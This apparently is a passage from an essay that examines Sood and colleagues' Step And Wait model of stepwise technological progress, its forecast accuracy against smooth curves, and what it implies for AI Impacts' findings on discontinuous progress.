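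The 2012 study by Sood and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model. They collected records for 26 technologies in six markets and used 25, because one had only a single observation. They chose the markets for their variety and long histories, so the sample does not depend on somebody having noticed a jump, as much of AI Impacts' sample does. In each market they followed the quality that mattered most to buyers:

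- light per watt for outdoor lighting
- data stored per square inch for computer memory
- pixels per square inch for monitors
- dots per square inch for printers
- megabits per second for data transfer
- energy per kilogram for car batteries

For each year, the researchers recorded the best performance of any product on sale that used the technology. This measure excludes experimental machines and one-off feats, which set several of the records in AI Impacts' survey. If the data had a gap and performance had changed by the end of it, they treated the years in the gap as missing. They had data for 804 of 901 possible technology-years.

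They counted any improvement as a step, however small. A record of the best product on sale is bound to contain flat stretches, like the record for bridge spans, so the steps are weak evidence against gradual progress. The size of the steps matters more, as does whether a model that includes them forecasts better than a smooth curve.

The researchers called their model Step And Wait, or SAW. It estimates the size of the next step and the time until it arrives:

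expected step = M × a × b

expected wait = K × c × d

M and K are the same for every technology. The terms a and c vary by technology, since some tend to have larger steps or longer waits. The terms b and d adjust for conditions, such as the number of competing technologies. The model estimates a and c from the technology's own history and from the other technologies, so it can make forecasts even for a technology with no history yet.

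The average step in performance ranged from about 10 percent for arc-discharge lamps to nearly twelvefold for copper and aluminium data cables. The average wait between steps ranged from 15 months for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent lamps. These are the model's estimates, so each technology's figures partly reflect data from the others.

Newer technologies had larger steps and shorter waits. Technologies with more competitors had smaller steps and longer waits, which fits the idea that the technologies were competing for limited money and researchers. Technologies with long average waits in the past tended to have larger steps.

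### SAW against smooth curves

Sood and colleagues tested the SAW model by using earlier data to forecast the last five years of data, from 2005 to 2009. They compared it with an exponential curve and three S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. They also compared it with two other models with irregular steps and a forecast of no change in performance.

Sood and colleagues tested the smooth curves on fairly favorable terms. Their online appendix describes new versions of these curves that, like SAW, could use data from all the technologies at once and account for conditions such as competition. The researchers also made each curve pass through the last known data point, which generally improved its forecasts.

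The table gives the median error for each method on a logarithmic scale, where 0.20 is an error of roughly 20 percent.

| Method | Shape | Without conditions | With conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAW | steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | flat | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Gupta | steps | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
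| Tobit II | steps | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

SAW had the smallest error in both columns. But the forecast of no change also beat every smooth curve, which suggests that much of SAW's advantage came from predicting no change. Eleven of the 25 technologies had average waits of more than five years, so many of those eleven were likely to have no step during the test.

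The results for individual technologies are consistent with this. SAW was best or tied for best on ten technologies, and on five of those its error rounded to 0.00. An error that small is easy to achieve if performance stays flat and the model predicts a wait, but very hard if the model has to predict the size and date of a step. SAW did much worse on some technologies that were difficult for every method. Its error was 1.21 for fibre optics, compared with 0.45 for the Gupta model, and 1.61 for magneto-optical storage, compared with 0.88 for Tobit II.

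SAW's lead also depends on the measure of error. When the researchers divided each error by the technology's level of performance, SAW's median error was 5 percent without the extra conditions and 7 percent with them. The median error was 6 percent for the forecast of no change and 7 percent for three of the four smooth curves with the extra conditions.

One model with steps, Tobit II, had larger errors than all three S-curves when none of them used the extra conditions. The test is therefore good evidence that performance often stays flat for several years, but weaker evidence that researchers can predict the next step. A five-year test is also weak evidence about which method would be best over several decades, when a forecast of no change would miss many steps.

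### Converting a step into years of progress

A typical step in these data is not a discontinuity of even ten years. Take gas-discharge lamps, which improved by an average of 0.27 on a natural logarithmic scale, or 31 percent, after an average wait of 14.02 years. Their average rate of progress was:

0.27 ÷ 14.02 = 0.0193 a year

AI Impacts' exponential formula divides the size of a step by this rate and subtracts the wait. For an average step after an average wait, that gives:

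0.27 ÷ 0.0193 − 14.02 = 0 years

If a technology normally advances in steps, a typical step does not put it ahead of its trend. A gas-discharge lamp that improved by the usual 31 percent after 20 years without improvement would still be about six years behind its trend. It would have to improve by about 78 percent to be ten years ahead.

The next table shows how much an advance would have to multiply performance to be ten years ahead after an average wait.

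| Technology | Average wait | Average step | Step needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 19.7 years | 1.12 times | 1.18 times |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 14.0 years | 1.31 times | 1.59 times |
| Optical storage | 10.8 years | 3.6 times | 12 times |
| Galvanic batteries | 5.7 years | 1.40 times | 2.5 times |
| LED lamps | 3.6 years | 1.40 times | 3.6 times |
| LCD monitors | 3.3 years | 1.65 times | 7.5 times |
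| Inkjet printers | 2.2 years | 2.5 times | about 160 times |
| Magnetic storage | 1.25 years | 1.42 times | 23 times |

To count as a large discontinuity, an incandescent lamp needed a step only slightly larger than usual, while an inkjet printer needed one so large that it is hard to imagine. The percentage gain alone is a poor guide to the size of a discontinuity. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 raised the airspeed record by 38 percent, which AI Impacts measured as a 19-year discontinuity. The average step for LED lamps was slightly larger, at 40 percent, but it was worth less than four years of progress, even before subtracting the time since the previous step.

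The result also depends on which growth rate is used. Sood and colleagues also fitted an ordinary exponential curve to each technology. With those growth rates, the average step is at least ten years ahead for only two of the 25 technologies. These are microwave lamps, at about 27 years, and liquid crystal on silicon displays, at about 19. Both figures are doubtful because the growth rates are close to zero and rounded to two decimal places. The displays had also been on sale for only a few years, so the estimate of their average step relies heavily on other technologies.

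A linear trend would make some ordinary steps look like discontinuities. If gas-discharge lamps had taken four average steps since their introduction, the next one would put them about 12 years ahead of a straight line through their history. But when a technology's performance grows by similar percentages, its graph curves upward, so under AI Impacts' rules a researcher would normally use the exponential formula.

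### How often ordinary steps would produce a jump

Steps and waits vary around their averages, so an unusually large step will sometimes follow an unusually short wait. A simplified version of the model shows how often this could produce a discontinuity. Suppose that a technology's average wait is T years and its average rate of progress is known. Suppose also that waits and step sizes (converted into years of progress) are independent and exponentially distributed, so small values are common and very large ones are rare.

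A step is at least x years ahead if it is worth at least x years more than the wait before it. For a wait of W years, the chance of this is e^(−(W + x) ÷ T). Averaging over all possible waits gives:

chance of a jump of at least x years = ½ × e^(−x ÷ T)

| Average wait | Chance that a step is 10 years ahead | Chance that a step is 100 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 years | 0.02% | practically zero |
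| 5 years | 7% | about one in a billion |
| 14 years | 24% | 0.04% |
| 100 years | 45% | 18% |

The exact percentages depend on the assumed distribution, which may understate how often real steps are very large. Even so, moderate jumps would be unsurprising in a technology that improves every decade or two, and would need no unusual cause. Jumps of more than a century would be common only if new records were very rare, as they were for the height of structures in the ancient world. This supports Grace's decision not to count many of the measured jumps as robust.

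Ordinary variation explains the first non-stop transatlantic flight much less well. Ocean liners had broken the speed record many times between 1841 and 1909, so if the flight were just another such step, a lead of 351 years, or even 101 years on an exponential trend, would be extremely unlikely.

Uneven progress over a few years is therefore compatible with AI Impacts' finding that large, robust jumps are rare. But the business studies do not confirm that finding, because they would miss one of the main ways such jumps happen. Several of AI Impacts' largest jumps occurred when a new technology replaced an older one, as when aeroplanes replaced ships or nuclear weapons replaced chemical explosives. Sood and colleagues followed each technology separately and divided its performance by its performance in its first year, so every technology starts at one, even if its first product was far better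 than anything that used an older technology.

Two of their cases suggest that new products did not usually enter these markets with such a lead. Inkjet printers had the lowest performance in their market when they first appeared, and became dominant through small, frequent steps. LCDs first appear in the data in 1967, 29 years before they first passed cathode-ray tubes. Tracking the best product in each market, regardless of technology, would show whether the other markets were similar and let researchers compare the trends directly with those of AI Impacts.
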